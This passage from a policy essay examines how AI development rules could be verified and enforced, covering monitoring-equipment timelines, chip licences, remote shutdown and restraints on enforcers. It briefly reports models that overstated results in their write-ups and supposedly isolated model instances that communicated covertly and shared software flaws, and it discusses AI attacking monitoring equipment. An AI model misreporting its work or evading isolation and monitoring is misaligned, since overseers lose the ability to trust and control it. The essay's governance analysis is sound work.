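| 1972 | The first comprehensive safeguards agreement takes effect, in Finland | The treaty's requirement that states without nuclear weapons accept inspection |
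| 1978 | The main suppliers publish common export rules | India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada |
| 1997 | The IAEA adopts the Additional Protocol | The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 |
| 1999 | The IAEA concludes for the first time that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use | The new powers under the protocol |

Technology caused some of these delays, but Panda considers politics the main obstacle throughout. In Iraq, inspectors had photographs of the hidden equipment within about six weeks of arriving. Governments took another six years to agree on the Additional Protocol, and it still applies only to states that choose to accept it.

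## Is there enough time to build it?

Whether there is enough time depends on the rule being verified, how long the equipment takes to build, and when AI systems can do most of the work of AI research. Governments could enforce some rules on AI now but might not be able to verify others until the 2030s. People who want to verify these rules may have only a few years. Nuclear inspectors had decades to improve their methods, and the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changed during that time.

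### How long the equipment would take

In 2025 Harack and colleagues rated whether states could verify several kinds of agreement immediately, and whether they could after five years of serious effort. Rules on data-centre computation went from "no" to "yes". They chose five years as the interval for the comparison, and elsewhere they write that "a few years of intense work" would probably be enough. That work would include designing and installing monitoring devices and setting up a jointly trusted data centre. They rated a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies only a "maybe" after five years.

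Astral Codex Ten's description of Plan A's verification supplement gives a much shorter time for the monitoring equipment, one to two years. The blog's author contributed to Plan A and had recently recommended grants to organisations working on such equipment, so the blog is well informed but not neutral.

The estimates partly cover different work. Plan A starts with inference-only verification and adds checks on training later, whereas Harack and colleagues considered rules on both development and deployment. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against relying almost entirely on the inference-only step. Governments may refuse to sign an agreement that bans all training.

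Once the equipment is ready, it still has to be installed in data centres. The world's 20.2 million AI chips would fill about 280,000 racks of 72 chips each. If 500 crews each equipped one rack a day, the work would take about a year and a half. Harack and colleagues allow for installation, but the one to two years given for Plan A covers only getting the technology ready.

### What can go into existing data centres

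The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks verifiers can establish, now or soon, how much compute a party has, where it is, and how the party splits it between training and inference. Harack and colleagues would dispute that verifiers can establish the split that soon for an agreement between rivals. IFP thinks enforcement within one country may be feasible today without new technology.

An international agreement signed today would require large-scale inspections or data centre closures, so IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become "a euphemism for pausing".

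Engineers could add network taps, power sensors and bandwidth limits to the chips already in use. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) lists the capacity to retrofit data centres for inference-only checks among the work still to be done, though parts of it have begun. Even retrofitting may be too slow or intrusive for some sites, so researchers at the AViD workshop also discussed methods that don't change the hardware, such as memory wipes.

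Features inside the chip, such as those that Ammann and Dalrymple propose in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, take longer. Suppose chips with these features went on sale in January 2029 and replaced all other models, and the world's compute doubled every year. Two years later, the new chips would provide three-quarters of all compute. But the old chips would still provide as much compute as the whole world had when sales began, easily enough for a forbidden training run. Governments would still have to retrofit the old chips, scrap them or keep them switched off.

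### When highly capable systems might arrive

IFP quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as aiming for a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. In January 2026, Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. Both men have products to sell and investors to impress, but they also see results that outsiders don't. In a simple METR model based on recent trends, AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

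In late July, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Four months later, in a conversation recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he called full automation slightly more likely than not in 2027.

The other guest was Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose median for "full automation" is 2040. It is unclear from Patel's summary whether that means AI research or all work. If it means all work, the gap between the two forecasts is less than 13 years. Their forecasts for an intelligence explosion are easier to compare. Kokotajlo puts the chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep improving themselves very far on a fixed supply of chips and data. Even a 20% chance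 within about two years would be a good reason to start building the infrastructure now.

Direct tests of research ability give mixed results. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported testing whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Newer models did better, but the method was not new to them, so their scores are hard to interpret. But IFP describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in five to seven days, against 23% for two human researchers. Models that can beat people on one research problem and fail badly on another could still automate much of a company's work, but probably not all of it.

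It is also unclear how much the automation of AI research so far has accelerated progress. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at leading companies. As of August, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in AI abilities, though Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend in November.

By other definitions, highly capable systems are already here. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in early 2026 after the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the wrong hands, that ability could plausibly cause harm on a national scale. Developers also passed Baker and colleagues' threshold of thousands of high-end chips running for several months some time ago. The equipment is therefore already late for rules based on these definitions.

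### If serious work starts in January 2027

The table compares the building times with the forecasts, assuming that a well-funded effort begins in January 2027.

| When AI research becomes automated | Equipment takes one year (January 2028) | Two years (January 2029) | Five years (January 2032) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 (slightly more likely than not by then, Kokotajlo said in November) | Just too late | A year late | Four years late |
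| March 2028 (OpenAI's target) | Two months to spare | Ten months late | Nearly four years late |
| End of 2028 (Kokotajlo's median in July) | A year to spare | Just too late | Three years late |
| 2032 (METR's model) | At least four years to spare | At least three years to spare | Less than a year to spare |
| 2040 (Erdil's median for "full automation") | 12 years to spare | 11 years to spare | Eight years to spare |

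A one-year project would finish before every forecast date except the earliest, while a five-year project would finish comfortably early only on Erdil's forecast. The margins are thinner than they look because these dates are medians. If Kokotajlo's July forecast were right, a project that finished on its median date would still have about a 50% chance of being too late. Adding a year and a half for installation would also eliminate the margin for every forecast date before 2032.

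The equipment would still be useful if it arrived late. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China don't reach their agreement until 2029. If they had to begin by switching off most of their chips, each month saved in building the equipment would let the data centres reopen a month earlier.

### AI as builder and attacker

AI could shorten the work. It already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and one hope at the AViD workshop was that it would make formal verification easier, which uses mathematical proof to rule out whole classes of flaws in hardware and software. But AI can't do much to speed up the installation of devices or their inspection by rival governments. Suppose a five-year project consists of two years of research and three of manufacturing, installation and negotiation. Making the research ten times faster would cut the total only to 3.2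 years. AI systems that could speed up verification research tenfold could probably also speed up ordinary AI research, so highly capable systems would arrive sooner too.

The same systems could also attack the equipment. IFP estimates that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks doubles roughly every five months. If that rate continued, this ability would double nearly five times during a two-year project and 12 times during a five-year one. A device that resisted every attack in 2027 might be easy to break by the time it was in use.

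A cheating government could direct these attacks, or an AI system might attack the monitoring on its own. According to IFP, instances of OpenAI's models that were supposed to be isolated found ways to communicate during training and internal testing. They exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages and shared flaws they had found in software. This is a problem for designs that depend on keeping computers isolated from each other.

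Defenders can use AI to find flaws in the equipment before attackers do, and a very simple device has fewer flaws. An agreement that stopped AI from improving would also stop attackers from improving, except in secret projects. This is an argument for an early agreement with crude checks, because equipment that arrives later has to resist much stronger attackers.

### Better algorithms make a slow project harder

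While engineers build equipment for large data centres, better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Barnett's lowest estimate of this improvement is threefold a year, and IFP suggests it may be at least tenfold. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 after two years and about 400 after five. At the tenfold rate, it would take 1,000 chips after two years and, in theory, a single chip after five.

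A five-year project would therefore have to cover far smaller sites than a two-year one, and sites of 400 chips are much harder to find. Astral Codex Ten concludes that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, rivals who don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Rules that apply only to the most capable models at any given time would be less affected, since those models will probably still need large clusters.

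### What a crisis could pay for

Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only during crises, when people adopt whichever plausible plan is ready. A serious AI accident might release billions of dollars within weeks and change what governments will accept. Kokotajlo points out that the United States and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to close military coordination during the Second World War, even as Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project.

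Money can pay for several designs at once, as well as factories and installation crews, but it can't do much to shorten a six-month test of whether a device keeps working. IFP recommends following the precedent of Project Vela, through which the US defence research agency ARPA developed ways to detect nuclear tests. ARPA began the project in 1959, and the first Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, days after the partial test ban took effect. If ARPA had waited for the treaty, the satellites would probably have arrived years later.

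A crisis could also lead to worse rules. IFP fears, for example, that governments would ban data centres if they had no targeted option.

### Buying time

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect, and its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Only Anthropic's pre-training was paused, while its smaller experiments and its competitors' work continued. At that rate, gaining a year would take roughly 150 such delays.

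Cutting the compute available for research should achieve much more. Larsen estimates that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion would go about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. In Dean and Larsen's example, a slowdown reduces a company's capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%. If Larsen's relationship also holds for smaller cuts and every company made this cut, an explosion would take about two and a half times as long, so one that would have taken a year would take 18 months longer. Plan A's equipment might take about that long to get ready, and until then auditors could check the cut well enough for domestic purposes.

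The gain depends on China not catching up. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months and suggests extending it with tighter export controls, stronger protection for model weights and measures to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' answers. It thinks the lead could grow to more than two years in the best case, which would be enough for Plan A's equipment but not for a five-year project.

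A longer lead over China gives the United States more time but might also make China less willing to cooperate. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about much else, both think the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, Rhodium Group describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of chip controls, and expects something in between.

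### About fifty people

The work so far has not been a "serious effort". IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls even that figure optimistic. No organisation is responsible for ensuring the technology is ready when governments need it. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls this an "orphaned problem" that influential people have noticed but left to others. The article describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley where researchers tried to agree on the next steps and who should take them.

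If a working system needed 1,000 person-years, 500 people could finish it in two years, but 50 people would need 20. The five-year period in Harack and colleagues' assessment has therefore barely begun, although they published it more than a year ago.

The field is growing. The AViD workshop in May attracted about twice as many researchers and engineers as IFP counts as working on the problem. Attendees considered many of the methods not yet ready for large-scale use, but thought recent advances were making them feasible. Amodo is equipping a rack to re-run computations, and Lucid Computing is operating a testbed of H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan at Lucid's testbed and publishes the results, including failures, which makes the tests more informative than a demonstration by the company that sells the product.

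Most of the available funding is small. The AViD organisers offered quick research grants, and the funder Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for potential founders of new organisations. IFP offered $10,000 for each winning proposal, along with help finding money and a team. By IFP's figures, a single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million and a good test cluster tens of millions. The first hardware for Plan A would cost billions.

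The US government's role is still mostly at the proposal stage. IFP wants CAISI to have an annual budget of at least $84 million and to lead a consortium with industry that would share test clusters, offer prizes and build a fully verifiable data centre. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill from June that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and support independent verification organisations, though the headline suggests it may not pass.

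The Trump administration planned a dialogue with China on AI risk for September 2026. IFP recommended that the two governments use it to discuss which verification technologies they might accept and whether each other's officials or a third party should audit them. The governments can hold such talks before they have a treaty, and doing so could keep engineers from spending two years on a device that one side would never allow into its buildings.

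### Milestones for 2027

One working data centre would provide better evidence about building times than more expert estimates. A government could fund two competing teams to protect a single rack against hired attackers by June 2027, a cluster of 1,000 chips by December 2027, and three data centres owned by different companies by the middle of 2028. The teams would record how long each stage took, including repairs after successful attacks. If the first rack took a year instead of six months, governments should double the time allowed for the remaining stages and start planning for inspectors or shutdowns.

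Forecasts of when highly capable systems will arrive need similar checks. Epoch AI's test lost much of its value once the answer was available to newer models, so researchers could set aside a dozen unpublished training methods and test models on three each quarter. If models began to match the human results on most of them, governments could no longer plan around METR's forecast of 2032. The five-year project would look less hopeless if scores stayed near 15% through 2027 while the models improved at everything else.

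## Who would enforce the rules, and who would restrain the enforcers?

Monitoring equipment can reveal a forbidden training run, but people have to stop it. Suppose the company with 100,000 chips starts a run that will reach the cap of 10^26 operations in 29 days, and a power meter shows something odd on day 3. The company gets a week to explain. Inspectors then need five days to arrive and ten to re-run the records, and a panel takes another week to decide. The panel rules on day 32, three days after the run reaches the cap. If it could switch off the cluster on day 10, as soon as the explanation proved unsatisfactory, the run would be only about a third complete.

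An authority that can switch off a data centre on suspicion could also use that power to hurt a critic, a competitor or another country, so enforcement has to be fast but not arbitrary.

### From an alarm to a penalty

Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous findings first with a request for clarification, then with closer investigation, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties. This process can stall at any step.

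A company can answer each of the verifier's questions with another technical excuse. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could respond by checking more of the records from the suspicious site and assigning more analysts to it, much as the IAEA sometimes requires a plant to re-establish its whole inventory of nuclear material. This is slow and costly for the operator, so an honest one has a reason to keep good records.

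The prover can also refuse to let inspectors in. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries may also choose not to demand access. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site since 1997, but none has, even though several have accused each other of violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty treat refusal as a violation in itself. The treaty could also make access easier to grant by widening it in stages. The checking software would first release only a yes or a no. If doubts remained, it could release more detail, then the prover's own employees could examine the records, and foreign inspectors would read the code only as a last resort.

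Finding a state in breach of a treaty and punishing it can take years. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. The United States and China can each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves, so the main penalty for either breaking an AI treaty would probably be that the other stopped complying too.

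If a regulator penalizes only violations it is nearly certain of, a company can break the rules and avoid penalties by keeping the evidence just below the standard of proof. Suppose the regulator fines companies $1 billion when it is at least 90% sure of a violation. A company with ten incidents, each 30% likely to be a violation, would pay nothing. If the regulator scaled each fine to the probability of a violation, the company would pay $3 billion in total. But an honest company with faulty equipment would also pay, so scaling by probability seems better suited to temporary restrictions than to large fines.

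### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government has already shown it can act within days. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked for a voluntary framework under which the government could evaluate frontier models up to 30 days before release, and that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it shut the models down globally, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

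The models returned on July 1. OpenAI had limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the programme is now voluntary only in name. Conner (2026) makes the same case in *The Many Open Questions* but also wrote the Center's article, so the two are not independent. Organisations elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. The free-market R Street Institute calls the order against Anthropic the preclearance regime that the president had disavowed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a licensing system that companies cannot refuse.

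"Licensing" seems a fair description, though only two companies' releases support it. The order also left a safety gap. It restricted foreigners' access to finished models, so Anthropic's American staff could presumably have kept using them to build the next ones.

The choice of target was hard to explain. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, according to Lawfare. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The security concerns may have been genuine, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly. But nobody outside the government could tell whether the controls were meant to improve safety or to punish the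 company.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Export law covers the release of controlled technology to foreigners, but the letter to Anthropic required a licence for the two models by name, without specifying which controlled information they might reveal. Harvard Law Review notes that the department itself does not count merely potential access as a release. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a general licensing system without statutory authority.

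The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so companies have to satisfy a standard that the public cannot read. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

### State and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much more transparent and much weaker. It covers frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for these larger developers. New York's similar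 RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a permit to train a model.

Congress could override these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years in exchange for federal rules.

The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to investigate general-purpose models, restrict or recall them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission could start using those powers in August 2026. An amendment in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The delay mainly affects particular uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants or controlling medical devices, rather than the training of frontier models.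 But the Act mostly governs models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover a model that an American company used only for its own research.

### Amodei's legislative plan

On September 29, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed binding legislation with five parts:

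- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outsiders they licensed, would test the models. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
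- For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could extend this waiting period.
- An agency would block models that reached certain levels of ability until their safety and security had improved to match.

The power to block training is the most far-reaching part. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls it close to a "license to train". Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent secretive judgements like those Anthropic experienced in June. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits. In June, Anthropic had proposed fines tied to global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

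On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI ability but named no government role and no means of enforcement. That would leave the companies to police each other. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the political scientist David Karpf objects to borrowing the methods of bank supervision without the sanctions. He points out that bank examiners are effective because serious government penalties back them up.

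Supporters of a slowdown think Amodei's plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. He estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. Both estimates are very uncertain.

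The two sides also disagree about what the agency should measure. Amodei would rather limit models' capabilities than research compute, because capability limits reward companies for making models safer. Lifland expects endless disputes over whether a model is safe enough, given the state of the science, but still thinks the government should have the power to block a model. Capability limits are also harder to verify from outside than compute limits.

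David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. The seriousness of this problem depends on which companies the law covers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, but 20% for a start-up with $5 million. A revenue threshold like California's would answer most of the objection, but it would not stop large companies from using their expertise to influence how an agency defines dangerous abilities.

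Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation. A narrower bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

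Courts could limit such powers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. In 1965 the Supreme Court required film censors to bear the burden of proof and to go to court promptly. A similar rule for AI would force the government to justify a ban to a judge within days.

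### Chips that need permission to run

Laws work through orders to people, who can disobey or delay. Some researchers would build enforcement into the chips. The authority could sign a licence allowing a specific chip to perform a set number of operations. The chip would check the signature, count its operations and stop at the limit.

An H100 running at 40% of full speed would use an allowance of 10^21 operations in about 29 days. With monthly licences, the 100,000-chip cluster could therefore reach the cap before the authority could refuse a renewal. With weekly licences, the company could complete at most about a quarter of the run after the authority decided to stop it.

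Remote shutdown works the other way round, since the chips run until an order arrives. A chip could also contain the rule itself and refuse forbidden work, as in the FlexHEG design. These methods fail differently:

| Control | If the owner disconnects the chips | If a thief steals the signing key | If the authority goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | They stop when the licence runs out | The thief can license forbidden work | Every chip eventually stops |
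| Remote shutdown | The order never arrives | The thief can stop any connected chip | Nobody can stop a violation |
| Built-in rule | The rule still applies | The thief can replace the rule | The rule still applies, but nobody can update it |

An expiring licence is harder to evade than a remote shutdown but more dangerous to honest users. If a cyberattack on the licensing office lasted longer than the licences, hospitals and banks that relied on AI would lose it even though they had broken no rule.

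### Four ways the controls could do harm

Nvidia emphasises the danger of stolen signing keys. In the August 2025 statement that rejected kill switches and backdoors, its chief security officer, David Reber, compared them to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 so that investigators could decrypt telephone calls. Within a year, the researcher Matt Blaze had found a way to defeat the feature that gave investigators access. The comparison is a fair warning about secret or hurried designs, but it doesn't show that every control must fail. Phones and computers already depend on signed updates whose keys would be extremely valuable to thieves.

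The chip-making state could also use the controls for coercion. Remote locks already work in wartime. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machines from a John Deere dealership in Ukraine and moved them to Chechnya, where they found that the machines had been locked remotely. China has taken the possibility seriously since at least July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying them. The shutdown of Anthropic's models a year later probably strengthened these fears, because Washington cut off every foreign customer at once, including those in allied countries. If the Chinese government expected the same treatment for chips, it would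 have another reason to build its own, which American licences could not control.

Verification could become surveillance of ordinary users. To re-run an AI model's answers, a verifier needs the prompts, which may contain medical details or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the prompts after perhaps a few days if the checks find nothing wrong, keeping them in the customer's own country, or storing only a random sample. Large customers could store their own records, and small ones could be exempt. Storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. A government could easily afford to keep everything, so the limit would have to come from law. Baker and colleagues also warn that better lie detectors might help inspectors in interviews but would be easy to abuse.

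Whoever grants permission also gains political power. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party early access to the newest models before an election, or who delays a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The secrecy of the current framework would make either hard to detect. A licence for chips would extend that power from new models to nearly everything customers do with AI.

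### Safeguards and their price

The usual way to restrain enforcers is to require several approvals. Cryptographers can divide a signing key so that, for instance, at least three of five holders must cooperate to use it. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.1%. Five officials whom the same president can dismiss are not independent, so the holders would need to work for different employers, preferably in different countries.

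Requiring more approvals also makes it harder to act. Suppose each of the five has a 70% chance of approving a justified shutdown. At least three would approve about 84% of the time, but all five would approve only about 17% of the time.

Every way of dividing the keys between rival states has a drawback. If a shutdown needed both American and Chinese approval, a government that was cheating would refuse. If each licence renewal needed both, either government could stop the other's AI industry at will. Letting each country license its own chips while the other monitors would remove that leverage, but then only the threat of retaliation would enforce the agreement.

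Publishing the designs would let outside experts look for weaknesses, though they would still have to confirm that the finished chips matched.

Baker and colleagues propose limiting verification to very large clusters. This addresses the fear of mass surveillance, but better algorithms will create pressure to lower the size threshold. A law could set the threshold and require a new vote for each reduction.

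The best safeguard is probably to separate measurement from control. A network tap that only copies traffic, or a power meter clamped around a cable, cannot turn anything off. A thief who stole either device's key could send false reports, but could not use it to shut down a hospital's computers. If the reports showed a violation, officials would have to go to court, send inspectors or cut the power, and each step gives somebody a chance to object.

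This adds delay, but often not much. A government can already order a company on its territory to stop, as the United States did in June. In such cases, a remote switch in the chip would add little and give hackers a new target. It would add more between rival governments, which can't send police into each other's territory, but fear of coercion is also greatest between them. Governments could therefore start with devices that only report, and add remote switches only if an agreement with a rival proved impossible without them.

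### Rehearsing a shutdown

A government could test its enforcers before it needed them. Over a year, an independent organiser could create 20 suspicious incidents at cooperating data centres, ten from real but harmless violations of a test rule and ten from innocent causes such as a broken meter. The enforcement body would not know which incidents were violations. If it stopped all ten violations within ten days each, the organiser could be 95% confident that it would stop at least 74% of similar violations that quickly. The organiser should also record how many innocent operators the enforcement body shut down and how long they waited to reopen.

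To test for favouritism, two panels could judge the same 40 case files, one with the companies' names and one without. If the panel that knew the names was consistently harsher towards the government's critics, the body would be unfit to hold the power to block training. A hired team should also try to forge a shutdown order with help from two of the five key-holders.

Drills cannot show how officials will behave under pressure from a president. To make that behaviour visible, the body would have to publish its standards, report every intervention within a few days and let a judge review it quickly. The best evidence of restraint would be a case in which a court overturned an order and the government complied. To be credible, the body would also have to take equally uncomfortable steps, such as issuing an order against a company that the government favoured or that held its defence contracts.
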